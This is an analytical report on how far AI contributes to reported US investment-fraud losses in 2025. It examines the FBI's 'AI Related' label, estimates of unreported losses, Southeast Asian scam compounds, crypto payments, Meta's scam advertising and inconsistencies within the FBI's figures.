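The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9500, Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act* (2026) lists investment scams among the frauds whose victims often have "no ability to deduct" their losses. This seems to conflict with the IRS guidance, under which investment scam victims have the best chance of a deduction. The bill would make a much clearer difference to people like Flowers, who sent money out of affection.

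The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9500, the "Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act"* (2026) estimates that the June version of the bill, which mostly covered losses from 2026 onward, would cost $6.5 billion over ten years. The House later extended the relief back to losses after December 31, 2020, so the version it passed probably costs more. *CFP Board, coalition press Senate on fraud victim tax relief* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Senate had not acted by mid-November. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new one.

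## The view that AI drives the losses and is undercounted

According to the agents who traced Kyle Holder's money, scammers probably used AI to take her savings without her realizing AI was involved. People who believe AI drives fraud losses think such cases are common, and that the $893 million in AI-tagged losses for 2025 is only a small part of the real total.

The FBI partly supports this view. It treats the gap between AI-tagged and total investment losses as a sign that many victims "do not realize the extent AI may be involved". *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), from the cybersecurity news site SecureWorld, calls the AI total "a floor, not a ceiling". *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE published in Fortune, goes further and describes the rising cost of scams as "fueled by huge advances in artificial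 intelligence and cryptocurrency".

The best argument for this view is that victims often cannot tell when a scammer has used AI. A message that an LLM wrote, translated or corrected looks like any other message, and a deepfake succeeds only if the victim takes it for real. Complaints are therefore most likely to mention AI when the scammers used it badly, or when someone later told the victim about it. If the tools keep improving, AI-tagged complaints could fall even as scammers use AI more.

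Many victims don't notice the fraud itself for a long time. According to SecureWorld, in 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of crypto investment scams, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. People who still trust the scammer are unlikely to wonder whether AI wrote the messages.

But the FBI's figures don't show that AI use is undercounted. The gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion would be the same if scammers had used no AI in the other cases. It shows that most complainants didn't mention AI, but it doesn't explain why they didn't.

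SecureWorld also goes beyond its FBI source when it writes that crypto investment scams "now rely on AI" to win trust faster. In describing these scams, the FBI mentions forced labor, psychological manipulation and fake platforms, but not AI. Calling the total a minimum also assumes that the complainants who mentioned AI were right that it was used.

The argument combines two gaps in the data. Some victims report the fraud without recognizing that AI was used, so their losses are in the FBI's total but not in its AI figure. Others never report the fraud, so their losses are in neither figure.

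### When victims report the fraud but miss the AI

The FBI doesn't estimate how often victims fail to notice that a scam used AI. The table below shows how much investment fraud would involve AI under three assumptions, none of which is an estimate.

| Assumed share of investment losses involving AI | Losses involving AI | Multiple of the AI-tagged $632 million | Share of untagged losses in which AI went unmentioned |
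|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2.2 billion | 3.4 | 19% |
| 50% | $4.3 billion | 6.8 | 46% |
| 90% | $7.8 billion | 12.3 | 89% |

The 25% assumption holds if AI played some part in about a fifth of the losses without an AI tag, which seems plausible given how cheap translation and writing tools are. Complaints can't show which row is closest to the truth. Interviews with people who have worked for scam operations are better evidence.

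AI caused a loss only to the extent that the victim would have kept the money without it. Suppose the scammers who took $50,000 from the retired teacher had used AI only to correct their spelling. The whole $50,000 would count as a loss involving AI, but the scammers would probably have taken most or all of it anyway.

Scammers could therefore use AI widely without it adding much to losses. If they used AI in 90% of investment losses but it raised their takings in those cases by 10%, it would have caused about $0.7 billion of the $7.8 billion. If they used it in 25% but it doubled their takings, it would have caused about $1.1 billion. Scammers may also use AI mainly to save on wages, which could raise their profits without costing victims more.

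Losses reported to the FBI were already rising quickly before most people had access to a capable chatbot, so AI alone doesn't explain the growth. Total losses rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Losses then rose by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. In dollars, though, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest of the five, at more than $4 billion each, so AI may have helped to sustain the growth.

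### When victims report nothing

Even if every AI-related complaint were labeled correctly, IC3's totals would exclude the losses of people who never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tries to estimate these losses in *The Scam Economy* (2026). It uses a 2017 survey of 51,200 adults by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department, in which about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the fraud to law enforcement. At that rate there are about seven victims for each one who reports, so the Federation multiplies the losses reported to IC3 by 7.1 (1 ÷ 0.14).

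In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America applied this multiplier to the 2025 figures:

- all losses: $20.9 billion becomes $148.2 billion
- investment fraud: $8.6 billion becomes $61.4 billion
- AI-tagged losses: $893 million becomes $6.3 billion

The press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". This is a mistake because the $148.2 billion total already includes the AI-tagged losses. Despite the title, the total also includes about $11 billion in losses for complainants outside the United States.

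A more serious problem is that the Federation uses 14%, which is a share of victims, as a share of dollars. A group of 100 victims might include 90 who lose $1,000 each and ten who lose $100,000 each, for a total of $1.09 million. If nine of the 90 and five of the ten go to the police, 14% of the victims have reported, but those 14 people lost $509,000, nearly half of the money. Multiplying that by 7.1 gives $3.6 million, more than three times what the whole group lost.

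Real losses are also concentrated among a small share of victims. Among fraud victims aged 60 and over who reported to the FTC in 2025, the 6% who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). If people with large losses report more often, the true multiplier for dollars is lower than 7.1, perhaps much lower.

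The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges this possibility but says there is no reliable national estimate to use instead. The opposite could also be true for some frauds, because a person who has lost everything to a romance scammer may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

The survey is also old. IC3 received 288,012 complaints in 2015 and more than a million in 2025. If part of that growth came from victims becoming more willing to report, 14% is now too low. A Pew Research Center survey from April 2025, which the Federation cites, found that 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement.

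Pew's figure covers only people who lost money. The Federation cautions that the figure may therefore overstate reporting, but the narrower group suits the Federation's purpose because it is trying to estimate those people's losses.

Applying one rate to every crime adds to the error. Business email compromise makes up $21.6 billion of the Federation's estimate, but the 14% rate comes from a survey of individuals. Companies have a strong reason to report a diverted wire transfer, because reporting it quickly gives them some chance of getting the money frozen. The multiplier also enlarges any double counting in the FBI's data, such as recovery scam complaints that include money lost in an earlier fraud.

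### Is 7.1 a conservative choice?

The Consumer Federation of America defends a multiplier of 7.1 as "the conservative choice" because some studies have found reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25. Good evidence supports this position. In 2018 Donna Gregory, who then ran IC3, estimated that its complaints represented only 10–12% of victims. The FTC's 2026 testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy*, cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints.

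The survey's 14% also includes people who went only to their local police. Many of them presumably never filed a complaint with IC3, so the share of victims in the FBI's data could be well below 14%.

But the Federation's March report also calls its estimate "a floor", and the evidence it cites doesn't support that. Besides Pew's 26%, it cites a review by the Stanford Center on Longevity that put reporting rates at 20–50%. Some of these surveys may count reports to bodies other than the police, which would make them a poor match for IC3. The next table applies the different rates to the 2025 losses, using the Federation's simple method.

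| Reporting rate | All losses | AI-tagged losses | AI-tagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (research cited by the FTC) | $435 billion | $18.6 billion | 4.3% |
| 10% (Gregory's lower figure) | $209 billion | $8.9 billion | 4.3% |
| 14% (Bureau of Justice Statistics) | $148 billion | $6.3 billion | 4.3% |
| 26% (Pew) | $80 billion | $3.4 billion | 4.3% |
| 50% (top of Stanford's range) | $42 billion | $1.8 billion | 4.3% |

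The estimates differ by a factor of ten, and all of them treat a share of victims as a share of dollars. The 4.8% figure is probably the least suitable for investment fraud, because it comes from mass-market frauds, which tend to involve smaller sums.

The method multiplies every figure by the same number, so AI's share is the same in every row. The $6.3 billion is therefore not evidence that AI plays a larger part in fraud than the FBI's figures indicate. The method also does not correct for victims who reported a fraud but did not realize AI was involved.

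If AI played a part in half of investment losses, and true losses were 7.1 times those reported, investment losses involving AI would be about $31 billion, almost 50 times the FBI's $632 million. This estimate depends on an untested assumption about AI's share of losses and a multiplier that may be several times too high.

The Consumer Federation of America also tries to confirm its method with a 2024 consumer survey by the financial services company IPX1031. The survey implies annual losses of $128 billion, close to the Federation's estimate of $119 billion for 2024. This is weaker support than the similar totals suggest, because the victim counts and average losses behind them are very different. The survey implies about 80 million victims who lost an average of $1,600 each, while dividing IC3's 2024 complaints by 14% gives about 6 million victims who lost an average of more than $19,000.

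### What the Federal Trade Commission estimates

The FTC, which also estimates unreported fraud, recorded 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. About half of the losses came from investment scams. According to the FTC, total losses were about 25% higher than in 2024 and the highest on record.

The FTC's total overlaps with IC3's because IC3 is one of nearly 180 organizations that contribute reports to the FTC's database. But the database can't contain all of IC3's losses, since IC3 recorded $17.7 billion in cyber-enabled fraud alone, which is more than the FTC's total.

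The FTC says the rise in reported losses since 2020 comes largely from a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more. It doesn't mention AI, but AI could still have contributed, because the FTC describes whose losses grew without explaining why the scams succeeded.

In the same testimony, the FTC estimated that fraud, including unreported cases, could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That figure was the top of the FTC's range, not its best guess, but Fortune reported that real losses "were close to $200 billion".

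The FTC's latest report to Congress, from October 2026, estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, compared with the $3 billion they reported losing, according to Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans Over 60*. The top of the range is 47% higher than a year earlier, but it is also almost nine times the bottom, so the range gives little indication of how fast true losses are growing.

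The FTC warns that the extent of underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". If only 4.8% of the money older people lost was reported to the FTC, their true losses would be about $63 billion. If every loss of $100,000 or more was reported, and the 4.8% applied only to smaller losses, the total would be about $21 billion. This rough calculation is not the FTC's own, but it shows that the assumption about large losses can change the estimate threefold.

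The low end of the FTC's range also casts doubt on 7.1 as a minimum multiplier. Dividing the $3 billion that older people reported to the FTC by the Federation's 14% gives about $21 billion, well above the FTC's low estimate of $13.5 billion. Older people reported $7.7 billion in losses to IC3 in 2025, which the Federation multiplies to $55 billion, even further above that estimate. Their true losses were less than twice what they reported to IC3 if the FTC's low estimate is right, and about 15 times as much if its high estimate is right.

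The Federation wants both agencies to publish estimates that correct for underreporting, broken down by type of scam. The Government Accountability Office has recommended a government-wide estimate of scam losses and a common definition of scams. The FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

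## The view that organised crime, crypto payments and online platforms matter more

Investment fraud was growing quickly before generative AI was widely available, and much of what sustains it has little to do with AI. Criminal groups run it with cheap or forced labor, collect most of the money in cryptocurrency and find many of their victims on social media.

Different organizations argue different parts of this case. The UN human rights office's report *A Wicked Problem* (2026) focuses on the criminal groups and their workers. The Associated Press and FRONTLINE, in an investigation published in Fortune, stress how much scammers rely on cryptocurrency, and the Consumer Federation of America blames social media platforms. None of them denies that AI matters, and the Associated Press and FRONTLINE also blame it for the rising costs.

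### Investment losses before and after ChatGPT

The table shows investment fraud reported to IC3 since 2020. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from the FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report*, and the later ones from its 2025 report.

| Year | Losses | Increase | Percentage increase | Complaints | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.34 billion | – | – | 8,788 | $38,000 |
| 2021 | $1.46 billion | $1.12 billion | 333% | 20,561 | $71,000 |
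| 2022 | $3.31 billion | $1.86 billion | 127% | 30,529 | $108,000 |
| 2023 | $4.57 billion | $1.26 billion | 38% | 39,570 | $115,000 |
| 2024 | $6.57 billion | $2.00 billion | 44% | 47,919 | $137,000 |
| 2025 | $8.65 billion | $2.08 billion | 32% | 72,984 | $119,000 |

Losses grew almost tenfold between 2020 and 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused the increase. They grew by a factor of 2.6 over the next three years.

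Losses to crypto investment fraud rose from $907 million in 2021 to $2.57 billion in 2022, and the increase accounted for about 90% of that year's growth in investment losses. The FBI described scammers who hijacked social media accounts to promote fake investments to the owner's friends, and others who posed as celebrities and befriended their targets. AI can make a fake celebrity more convincing, but the method was already profitable.

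Losses rose by $2.0 billion in 2024 and $2.1 billion in 2025, the largest increases so far in dollars, but percentage growth was much slower than in 2021 and 2022. Neither fact is strong evidence about AI's role, because percentage growth usually slows as a total gets larger, and a large industry can add $2 billion a year without any new technology.

The trend also can't show what would have happened without AI. Losses might have kept rising by $1.86 billion a year, as they did in 2022. They would then have reached $8.9 billion in 2025, slightly more than the actual figure, and AI would seem to have added nothing. But if the fraud would otherwise have leveled off in 2022, perhaps because more people had learned to recognize it, AI could account for as much as $5.3 billion of the losses in 2025.

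The number of complaints gives some support to the AI explanation. Complaints grew faster in 2025 than in any year since 2021, while the average loss fell, which is roughly what one would expect if AI let each scammer talk to more people at once. These changes could equally reflect a greater willingness to report, or the spread of investment clubs and other schemes that take smaller sums.

### Scam compounds and forced labor

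The FBI says that organized criminal enterprises based in Southeast Asia carry out most crypto investment fraud, using victims of human trafficking as forced labor. Many of these victims work in scam compounds, guarded sites for running online fraud. A US government strike force is pursuing the leaders, including affiliates of Chinese organized crime in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Some operators also have armed protection. According to OHCHR, in September 2025 the US sanctioned nine people working in the Myanmar town of Shwe Kokko under the protection of a militia, the Karen National Army.

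Survivors described compounds to OHCHR as self-contained towns, some larger than 500 acres, with high walls, armed guards, supermarkets and casinos. Recruiters had deceived most of the workers about the job or the conditions. Operators hold workers in debt bondage, withhold their wages and sometimes sell them to other compounds. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors and drew on statements from 45 more. These accounts are too few to measure how common each abuse is, but they come from several countries and describe much the same system.

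The best recent estimates suggest that the industry is very large. OHCHR cites a workforce of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries, and UN Geneva (2026) places these workers in Southeast Asia. About 74% of known compounds are in the Mekong region, according to satellite images and reports from the ground. OHCHR also cites an estimate that the industry is worth more than $43.8 billion a year in that region alone. It is more cautious about worldwide profits, which "some sources claim" are $64 billion a year.

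An industry with an estimated 300,000 workers could plausibly take tens of billions of dollars a year without AI. If it takes $64 billion a year, as estimated, that is about $213,000 per worker. The average investment complaint to IC3 in 2025 involved a loss of $119,000, so each worker would need to bring in fewer than two such victims a year. Both estimates could be well off, and many victims lose much less, but the total is still plausible for a workforce of this size.

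Compounds can also replace their workers easily. In February 2025, a large rescue operation freed about 7,000 people from compounds on the Thailand-Myanmar border in just over two weeks, but they made up only about 2% of the estimated workforce. OHCHR reports that compounds often reopen or move after a raid and quickly find new recruits. As long as trafficked labor is cheaper than AI, operators have little reason to automate.

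Cambodia has tested this on a larger scale. The authorities raided 972 scam locations and deported 23,760 foreigners between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). Yet Amnesty International identified 86 compounds operating there in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). The government had intervened at only 24 of them, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

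These counts probably measure different things. Amnesty looked for compounds, while the official list of "locations" may include single apartments and houses. The Straits Times reports signs that large compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. The rise from 53 to 86 may therefore reflect this splitting, or better detection, more than growth in the number of workers.

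Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* that some operators have moved abroad, including to Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan. One advertisement, posted on Telegram in October 2026, offered a model $4,000–5,000 a month for night shifts in Pakistan. A security analyst who has studied thousands of these ads told Le that they are typically for attractive women to appear in video calls for romance scams.

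AI can now produce live video, so an operator who pays that much for a real person presumably finds her more convincing or reliable than a deepfake. But scam operations also use AI. In September 2026, after an operation against scam centers in Phnom Penh, journalists at the city's police headquarters tried out AI software for manipulating images.

### Cryptocurrency as a means of payment

Fast, irreversible cryptocurrency payments make it much easier for a group in Myanmar to take money from someone in Ohio once it has won their trust. OHCHR repeats a claim that the growth of digital and crypto-based finance is a major driver of the industry's profits.

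The FBI charts the most common ways investment fraud victims paid. The largest share, 72%, is almost certainly cryptocurrency, because 84% of investment complaints mention it. The next largest, 19%, is probably wire and other bank transfers. The two cryptocurrency figures can differ because a complaint can involve cryptocurrency even if the victim paid the scammers in cash or through a bank.

Bank transfers give victims a better chance of recovery. IC3 has a team that works with banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The rate for all fraudulent transfers is probably much lower, because freezing the money depends on catching it before the criminals move it on.

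Few investment fraud victims benefit from this. Only 64 of the team's cases involved investment fraud against people aged 60 and over, who filed 16,926 investment complaints that year. Cryptocurrency is one reason. Another is timing, because someone who spends three months paying into a fake platform discovers the fraud too late for a bank to recall most of the payments, whatever method they used.

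AI can supply the convincing messages and voices that business email compromise depends on, but the scammers usually take the money by bank transfer. Reported losses from this fraud rose 27%, from $2.40 billion in 2021 to $3.05 billion in 2025, while losses from investment fraud grew almost sixfold.

If better-written messages were the main cause of rising losses, business email compromise should have grown much faster than it did. Its slower growth is probably the best evidence in the FBI's figures that payment methods matter. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies may have improved their payment checks, and AI is less useful for a fraud that takes one forged invoice than for one that takes months of conversation.

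Cryptocurrency's share of investment losses rose from 62% in 2021 to 78% in 2022 and about 89% in 2024, then fell to 84% in 2025. Scammers can also take large sums by other means. The FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collect gold, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Cryptocurrency seems to make fraud easier to run from abroad and on a large scale, but scammers can adapt if it becomes harder to use.

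Victims are unlikely to get their money back even when investigators can trace it. The Associated Press and FRONTLINE report in Fortune that Simon, a widower, lost $800,000 to a scammer calling herself Emily. The reporters used wallet addresses and leaked documents to trace his money to a compound in Myanmar, and also found Emily's fake profile and hundreds of pages of her conversations with Simon. He has recovered nothing. Of the 58 victims the reporters interviewed, only one had got any money back, and it came from her bank.

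### Scam advertising and first contact on social media

Scammers also need to find potential victims. People reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion of this. They often began with an ad or post offering to teach people to invest, or with a WhatsApp group full of supposedly successful investors.

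These losses also began rising before ChatGPT was released. They grew from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, an increase that makes up about half of the total rise up to 2025.

Scams that began on Facebook accounted for $794 million of the 2025 losses, those on WhatsApp for $425 million and those on Instagram for $234 million, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). Meta owns all three platforms, which together account for about 70% of the social media total. Kyle Holder's case also began with a WhatsApp message.

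Social media's share of all fraud is harder to establish. The $2.1 billion attributed to it is 13% of the $15.9 billion in losses that the FTC recorded. The true share is probably well above that, though nobody can say by how much, because the FTC has either no contact method or a less common one for most of the money. Social media, phone calls, websites and apps, texts and emails together account for $5.5 billion, and social media makes up 38% of that.

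The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta over scam ads, places social media "at the center of the scam economy". It argues that warning the public isn't enough while platforms let scammers reach people so cheaply. The AP and FRONTLINE investigation in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) makes the broader claim that American technology companies' products play a key role in turning fraud into a global industry.

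The most detailed evidence comes from Meta's own documents, which Reuters described in reports reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. In May 2025, its safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

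According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Other likely scammers could keep advertising at higher prices, which were meant to discourage them but also brought Meta more money per ad. Because Meta tailors ads to users' interests, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scam ads or because users had stopped bothering to report them.

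Even if the $16 billion is accurate, it shouldn't be compared with the FBI's loss figures, because it is worldwide advertising revenue and includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. The estimate that Meta is involved in a third of successful scams is more relevant, but some of those scams would have succeeded without Meta, because the scammers would have found their victims by text message or on a dating app.

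For a week in November 2025, Horwitz also ran test ads on Facebook and Instagram that promised a return of 10% a week. He placed them through advertising agencies, some of them from Meta's own list of partners. More than 20,000 people saw the ads and dozens responded. Meta's systems offered to improve the ads with AI. In a separate study, consultants working for Meta found that some advertisers in China used AI to forge documents in case Meta tried to verify them. AI can therefore contribute to the platform problem, although Horwitz's ads would probably have found an audience without it.

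### Where the two views make different predictions

If labor, payments and advertising matter most, fraud should fall when one of them becomes scarcer, even if scammers keep the same AI tools. Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is close to a test of this. In the second half of 2024, a special enforcement team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

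AI tools were available throughout, so enforcement probably explains most of the change. But the figures measure banned ads, not victims' losses, and the advertisers may have moved to other platforms while Meta was stricter.

According to another Meta document, described by the Pulitzer Prizes, scams on the company's platforms decline worldwide during Golden Week, the October holiday when hundreds of millions of Chinese people travel. The decline suggests that scams still depended on people at work, since fully automated fraud could continue through the holiday. Those people may still have been using AI for much of their work.

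This view also predicts that fraud can grow quickly where AI plays little part. In 2025 losses to government impersonation rose 97% and losses to fake technical support rose 46%, according to the Consumer Federation of America, but AI-tagged complaints make up less than 1% of the losses in each category. Losses to investment fraud, where AI tags are far more common, grew more slowly. This would be strong evidence if the AI tags were reliable, but it shows very little if victims of impersonation are less likely to notice AI.

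Investment losses that didn't involve cryptocurrency grew much faster in 2025 than those that did, which is evidence against the emphasis on cryptocurrency. If payment methods explained the growth in losses, those involving cryptocurrency should have grown faster, unless exchanges and banks had started to block more crypto payments.

The clearest test of whether labor limits the fraud would be a lasting fall in the number of people working in scam compounds. Losses should fall with the workforce if it does, but could hold steady or keep rising if AI can replace the workers. The crackdown in Cambodia has not yet provided that test, because many operators have moved elsewhere and nobody has a reliable count of the workers who remain.

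## What the FBI's "AI Related" label can and cannot show

The $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses is the total lost by people whose complaints mention AI, not a measure of how much scammers used AI. People who think AI drives investment fraud confuse the two when they treat the figure as a minimum, and so do doubters if they answer that it is only 7% of investment losses.

### What the label measures

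The FBI applies the label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". The definition doesn't require evidence, or even a claim, that the scammers used AI.

The headings of the FBI's tables, such as "AI References by Complaint Count", fit this definition. The FBI's text is less careful, describing some of the same complaints as scams "involving AI" or with a "likely AI-nexus". News coverage can go further, as when iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* says the $632 million "was confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud". However, the FBI doesn't describe any step at which its analysts confirm that scammers used AI.

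The label can be wrong in two ways:

| | Complaint mentions AI | Complaint doesn't mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers used AI | Correctly counted | Missed |
| Scammers didn't use AI | Wrongly counted | Correctly left out |

The "AI Related" label misses cases in which the victim doesn't notice the AI or doesn't mention it in the complaint. It can also be applied wrongly, such as when a victim mistakes a real video for a deepfake or when AI appeared only in the sales pitch.

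The cryptocurrency label has an equally loose definition, but it is probably much more accurate, because people usually know whether they paid in cryptocurrency.

### When AI is only the bait

Suppose the site that took the retired teacher's $50,000 had attracted her with an "AI trading bot" instead of a video of a businessman, but the bot didn't exist and a worker typed in her fake profits by hand. She would probably still mention the bot in her complaint, because she thought she was paying for it. Her $50,000 would then count toward the AI total even though the scammers had used no AI.

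A December 2025 lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes a similar sales pitch. The SEC alleges that four investment clubs and three supposed crypto trading platforms took at least $14 million from American investors between January 2024 and January 2025.

According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), the clubs were WhatsApp groups that found members through social media ads. In each group, a "professor" commented on the markets and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both sent trading tips that, the SEC says, they "falsely claimed were based on AI-generated 'signals.'" Some members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals, but at least some of these posts seem to have come from people involved in the scheme.

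The clubs then sent members to the trading platforms, where no trading took place. Most of the losses came from withdrawal fees and from deposits to buy newly issued crypto tokens, which were also fake. The supposed issuer of one token, NeuralNet, claimed to be combining AI with robotics and brain implants. One investor gave a courier $50,000 in cash, put the money into that token and believed he had made about $300,000.

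Victims would have struggled to describe this scheme without mentioning AI. Two of the clubs had "AI" in their names, AI Wealth and AI Investment Education Foundation. A complaint that only named one of them would still contain a reference to AI, though an analyst might not count it.

But the scammers also seem to have used real AI, because the SEC says some of the ads featured deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals. AI may therefore have helped attract some victims, even though the AI that was supposed to make them money didn't exist. The FBI's label doesn't distinguish between AI that scammers used and AI that they only claimed to have.

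The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also missed this distinction. It reported that the companies filled the chats with "AI-generated investment tips", repeating as fact the claim that the SEC calls false.

The SEC's account is still an allegation. A court entered a default judgment against AI Investment Education Foundation in April 2026, but in a separate case about misstatements in a form the company had filed with the agency (SEC, 2026).

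A single $14 million case also can't show how common this kind of bait is. Zamansky's *SEC Targets “Purported” Crypto Trading Platforms and Investment Clubs* (2026), a law firm's blog post, reports that the SEC issued an investor alert about such scams on the day it sued. The alert suggests that the agency didn't see the case as isolated.

The FBI's figures weakly suggest that some complaints get the "AI Related" label because scammers advertised AI, not because they used it. About 6.0% of investment complaints have the label, compared with 1.3% of complaints about all other crime types. Scammers may use AI more in investment fraud, but "AI" is also a selling point for an investment in a way that it isn't for a fake tax demand. Wrongly counted cases are therefore probably most common in investment fraud, the category with the largest AI losses.

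Even so, the $632 million probably understates reported investment losses to scammers who used AI. Suppose AI was only bait in 30% of it, or $190 million. Missed cases would offset that $190 million if scammers had used AI in just 2.4% of the $8.0 billion in untagged investment losses. If every tag were wrong, 7.9% would be enough. The true share is very likely higher than that because AI tools are cheap, but the label provides no evidence for it.

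### Sums that don't add up

The FBI breaks down the AI-tagged complaints by crime type, but the parts come to less than the whole. The 26 crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, while the FBI's totals are 22,364 complaints and $893.3 million. The breakdowns for all crime and for cryptocurrency also fall short:

| | Complaints missing from the breakdown | Losses missing | Average loss per missing complaint |
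|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 240,145 (24%) | $582 million (3%) | $2,400 |
| Cryptocurrency | 17,340 (10%) | $165 million (1%) | $9,500 |
| AI-tagged | 8,868 (40%) | $95 million (11%) | $10,700 |

The most likely reason is that many complaints have no crime type. The crime types for 2024 also leave out about 24% of that year's complaints. But under the FBI's rules, a descriptor is available "only after a crime type has been selected", so every AI-tagged complaint should have a crime type. Perhaps analysts don't always follow the rule, or the FBI found some of the references to AI in another way, such as a keyword search.

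Even if all of the missing $95 million had been lost to investment fraud, AI-tagged investment losses would be about $727 million, only 15% more than the FBI's figure.

Several other figures differ from one part of the report to another:

| Figure | Lower version | Higher version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with both AI and crypto labels | 7,623 | 8,712 | 1,089 |
| Losses in those complaints | $658.7 million | $741.6 million | $82.9 million |
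| Crypto investment fraud losses | $7.228 billion | $7.278 billion | $50 million |
| Crypto complaints, people aged 60 and over | 42,271 | 44,555 | 2,284 |
| Crypto losses, people aged 60 and over | $4.347 billion | $4.432 billion | $85.1 million |

The two totals for crypto investment fraud differ by a single digit and cover the same 61,559 complaints, so one may be a typing error.

Other differences could arise because the FBI produced its tables at different times. The FBI warns that its statistics are correct as of a particular date and may change, and the figures for older people seem to include a small example. One table has one more technical support complaint than another, and one fewer complaint about threats of violence. The losses for the two crime types differ by exactly $149,200, in opposite directions. An analyst almost certainly moved one complaint from one category to the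 other between the two counts.

That kind of revision is a less convincing explanation for the gap in complaints labeled both AI and crypto, where the higher count is 14% above the lower one. Alternatively, the lower count may leave out complaints with no crime type. If so, 1,089 such complaints would account for $82.9 million of the missing $95 million, an average of about $76,000 each. Losses that large would suggest investment fraud, in which case the true AI-tagged investment figure would be closer to $727 million than to $632 million. But it seems odd that these complaints would make up only 6% of those missing from the cryptocurrency breakdown and yet account for half of the money missing from it.

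The FBI gives Oregon's total losses as $193.2 million and its cryptocurrency losses as $545.9 million, which can't both be right because the total should include cryptocurrency losses. The cryptocurrency figure is about $251,000 per complaint, four times the national average, so it may include one or more complaints with hugely inflated losses. If the same error is in the national cryptocurrency total of $11.4 billion, that total is at least $353 million, or about 3%, too high.

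The error could also be in Oregon's overall total. If so, the state lost at least $545.9 million and should rank seventh in the country instead of 27th. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the lower figure by 7.1 to estimate Oregon's true losses at $1.37 billion, so any error in the FBI's total becomes about seven times as large in the estimate.

None of these discrepancies changes the broad picture of investment fraud. They matter more for the AI figures because those are small and have the largest gaps relative to their size.

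### Why the label can't show a trend

The label can't yet show a trend because there are no AI figures from before 2025, and a second year of data will still be hard to interpret. If AI-tagged investment complaints doubled in 2026, scammers might be using AI more, but victims might also have become quicker to suspect it, partly because of the FBI's own warnings about deepfakes. More fake investments might be advertising AI, or analysts might be applying the label, which was new in 2025, more consistently.

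The FBI could fill in some of the missing history by searching the descriptions that people wrote in 2023 and 2024, which it presumably still has, for the same references. Comparing how often victims mentioned AI each year would at least show whether 2025 was unusual.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

Some of these problems affect federal scam data generally. In April 2025, a year before the FBI published its AI figures, Bagdoyan and colleagues at the Government Accountability Office reported on complaint data from the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

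IC3 doesn't ask complainants what kind of crime they are reporting. Analysts work it out from the details on the form and the written description. IC3 used to let complainants choose the crime type, but FBI officials said complainants usually chose wrongly, which could send a complaint to the wrong investigators. If victims often can't identify the type of crime, they are unlikely to be much better at identifying the software used to commit it.

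The officials also said that many complainants may overstate their losses, either by mistake or to get attention sooner. Analysts are supposed to correct this when they record an adjusted loss, but the Oregon figures suggest that they miss some large errors.

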